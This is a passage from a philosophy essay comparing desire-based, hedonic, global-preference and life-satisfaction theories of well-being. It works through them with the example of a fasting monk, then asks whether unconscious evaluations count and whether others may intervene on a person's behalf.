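On this view, the fast is bad for a monk who does it purely from duty and finds nothing appealing in it. But Heathwood counts desires that come from a person's ideals, as long as the person is really drawn to their objects. Suppose the monk's attraction to food has a strength of 6 and his attraction to the fast a strength of 8. Fasting satisfies the second and frustrates the first, for a total of +2, and eating would give −2. If only duty moves him, the 8 becomes 0, so fasting scores −6 and eating +6. Two monks with the same hunger and equally firm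 convictions could therefore both fast, and only one would benefit.

*Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies, 2025) explains attraction in terms of pleasure. On his account, a person's attitude makes something good for her only if she is disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for her only if she is disposed to take displeasure in it. He describes Eva, whose parents taught her that it was better to walk to work through the park than through the city. She still believes this and values the walks, but takes no pleasure of any kind in them. Pallies thinks she would lose nothing if she gradually stopped valuing them.

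Eva's opinion is easy to dismiss because she adopted it without thinking and little depends on it. It is harder to dismiss the judgement of a monk who has examined his vocation for thirty years. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", conscious beings who never feel pleasure or displeasure but still want to advance science and help others. He thinks they can value their goals, which suggests that explicit judgement could matter to well-being even without pleasure or displeasure. Pallies replies that such beings would only act as if they cared, and challenges Chalmers to say what experience, apart from pleasure and displeasure, would amount to caring. It is hard to settle this by imagining Vulcans, because most people have never valued anything for years without getting some satisfaction from it.

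Pallies also points out that a person's preference can fail to show whether one option is good for them or the other is bad. In one of his examples, two violinists would both rather have an attentive audience than an inattentive one. The first expects to be ignored and would be thrilled by attention, while the second takes attention for granted and would hate to be ignored. Attention is very good for the first, and the lack of it is very bad for the second. Likewise, two fasting monks may both feel drawn to eat, one because he misses the pleasure of eating and the other because hunger torments him. The fast deprives the first monk of something good but actively harms the second.

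### Judgements about a whole life

Some philosophers think that a person's view of her life as a whole is what matters. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, argues for such a theory by imagining a harmless addictive drug. Someone injects you with it, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful. Going without for more than an hour would be very painful, but you have ample supplies and always take the drug in time.

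A theory that adds up all of a person's desires implies that the addiction benefits you. If each morning's desire for an injection has a strength of 10, a year of injections satisfies 3,650 units of desire, while your wish not to be an addict might have a strength of only 500. Parfit thinks it implausible that satisfying the daily desires makes your life any better.

Parfit proposes to fix the theory by counting only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of a life considered as a whole. You would globally prefer not to be addicted, and you took the morning desires into account when you formed that preference, so we don't need to count them again. Simply ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have wouldn't work. Someone in great pain wants it to stop and would also prefer not to have that desire, so if we ignored it, we would have to conclude that the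 pain was not bad for them.

Heathwood responds that the answer depends on whether the drug appeals to you. You gain nothing if you take it every morning without any enthusiasm, but you do benefit if you look forward to it and enjoy getting what you wanted, because an addiction with no bad effects is much like a new hobby. The drug case therefore gives little reason to favor the global preference theory over the genuine attraction theory, since both can explain why pointless urges do not count.

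The two theories disagree about the dutiful monk. He prefers a life that includes the fast. If that preference already allows for his hunger, the fast is good for him on Parfit's account, even if nothing about it appeals to him. Parfit mentions that Freud, near the end of his life, refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. On a view that counts preferences about one's own experience, refusing them made Freud's life better, although euphoria would have been more pleasant.

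We can't be sure the monk has allowed for his hunger. If he had just eaten a large meal when he decided to fast, he may have underestimated how bad the hunger would be, as office workers did when they ordered snacks on a full stomach. His being glad afterwards proves little, because he might have been just as glad if he had eaten. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, and never regretting the choice, whichever it is. To find out which evening was better, we would also need to know how glad he would have been if he had chosen the other.

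Social scientists often measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. Plant argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that equating well-being with life satisfaction gives the same theory as Parfit's, because a person who judges how her life is going overall has to compare it with how she wants it to go overall. The theory explains why it might be wrong to tell a poor, miserable painter that he would be better off as an accountant, if he firmly judges that he would not.

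Plant has two objections. The first is that people could have perfect lives just by deciding that their lives were perfect. A defender could reply that most people cannot change their judgements at will, and that global preferences are often about facts. For example, someone who wants to be a good parent can't become one by giving herself a high score. Plant answers that she could choose another standard, such as Paris being the capital of France, and be completely satisfied because it is met. She would have to care about that sincerely, which is also hard to do at will, but the objection requires only one person who could do it.

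The second, more serious objection is that dogs presumably cannot judge their lives as a whole, so on this theory nothing can be good or bad for them, and setting fire to a dog would not make it worse off. Defenders could say that well-being consists of happiness for dogs and life satisfaction for people. But at some point in human ancestry, a child who could just about judge its life must have been born to parents who could not quite do so. Plant finds it implausible that such a small difference would give parent and child entirely different kinds of well-being.

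The same point applies to the monk. If hunger is bad for a dog, it is hard to see why it should stop being bad for a man just because he can form an opinion about his life. His opinion may be a reason to think the fast as a whole is good for him. But the hunger is still bad for him, and if he could have had everything he values about the fast without it, he would have been better off.

### Evaluations that nobody notices

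A monk absorbed in prayer might not notice that he is hungry. His stomach would still send signals to his brain, and these might draw him towards the kitchen, but if nothing felt bad to him, it is hard to see how he would have suffered. An evaluation plausibly affects well-being only if it is conscious, or would become conscious in the right circumstances. Brain scans can pick up signs of habitual valuation in people whose choices show no trace of it. If these people are entirely unaware of the valuation, they probably lose nothing when they choose against it. Ruth's hunch meets the condition, because she is conscious of the verdict even though she cannot tell how she reached it.

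*Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, by Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, discusses the hypothesis that brains have subsystems with conscious experiences of their own, which the person cannot access. If the hypothesis is true, part of the monk's brain could be suffering from hunger while he sincerely denied it. However, many theories hold that a state is conscious only if it has the right connections to the senses, to other mental states and to behaviour, and few groups of neurons are likely to have them all. It is also hard to see how anyone would know what such a subsystem felt, as it could not report its experiences.

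Tomasik requires much less for a preference to count. He would give an extremely small weight even to a thermostat's "preference" for the temperature on its dial, though he says it is probably better to thwart ten million thermostats than to let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds. The mouse's discomfort matters even if the mouse does not think "I wish this would stop." Most people would agree about the mouse, including many who would give a thermostat no weight.

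### Acting for the losing side

If overruled evaluations count, other people might feel entitled to intervene on their behalf. Tomasik calls this danger neural authoritarianism. Suppose we could see that a man's neurons would, overall, accept a kick in the knee in return for a trip to an amusement park, but the man says he doesn't want to be kicked. Tomasik's intuition is that we should not kick him, because that would violate his liberty, though Tomasik feels some sympathy for the powerless neurons that are missing the rides. In the reverse case, where the man wants the deal but his neurons would dislike the kick more than they would enjoy the rides, Tomasik is more inclined to forbid it.

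Tomasik therefore sides with the man in the first case and with the neurons in the second, but both answers prevent the kick. He may be giving extra weight to avoiding harm, or he may think it worse to force an injury on someone than to stop them from accepting one. Neither reason depends on whether the man's judgment or his neurons' evaluation better represents what he prefers.

He would leave people alone in most cases, for two practical reasons. An outsider's idea of someone's neural preferences could easily be less accurate than what the person says. Even if it were more accurate, people would resent the control, and leaders could abuse it. Plant adds that justice or democratic legitimacy may require us to respect people's views about their own lives, even when we sincerely believe they would be better off if we didn't. So an abbot who thought the fast was bad for the monk could refuse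 to force him to eat without contradicting himself.

People can also take account of the losing side without reversing the decision. The abbot could keep the smell of baking bread away from the monk's cell. If Ruth takes A, she could spend some of her higher salary on regular trips home. Her dread would then affect how her life went, even though it had not decided which job she took.
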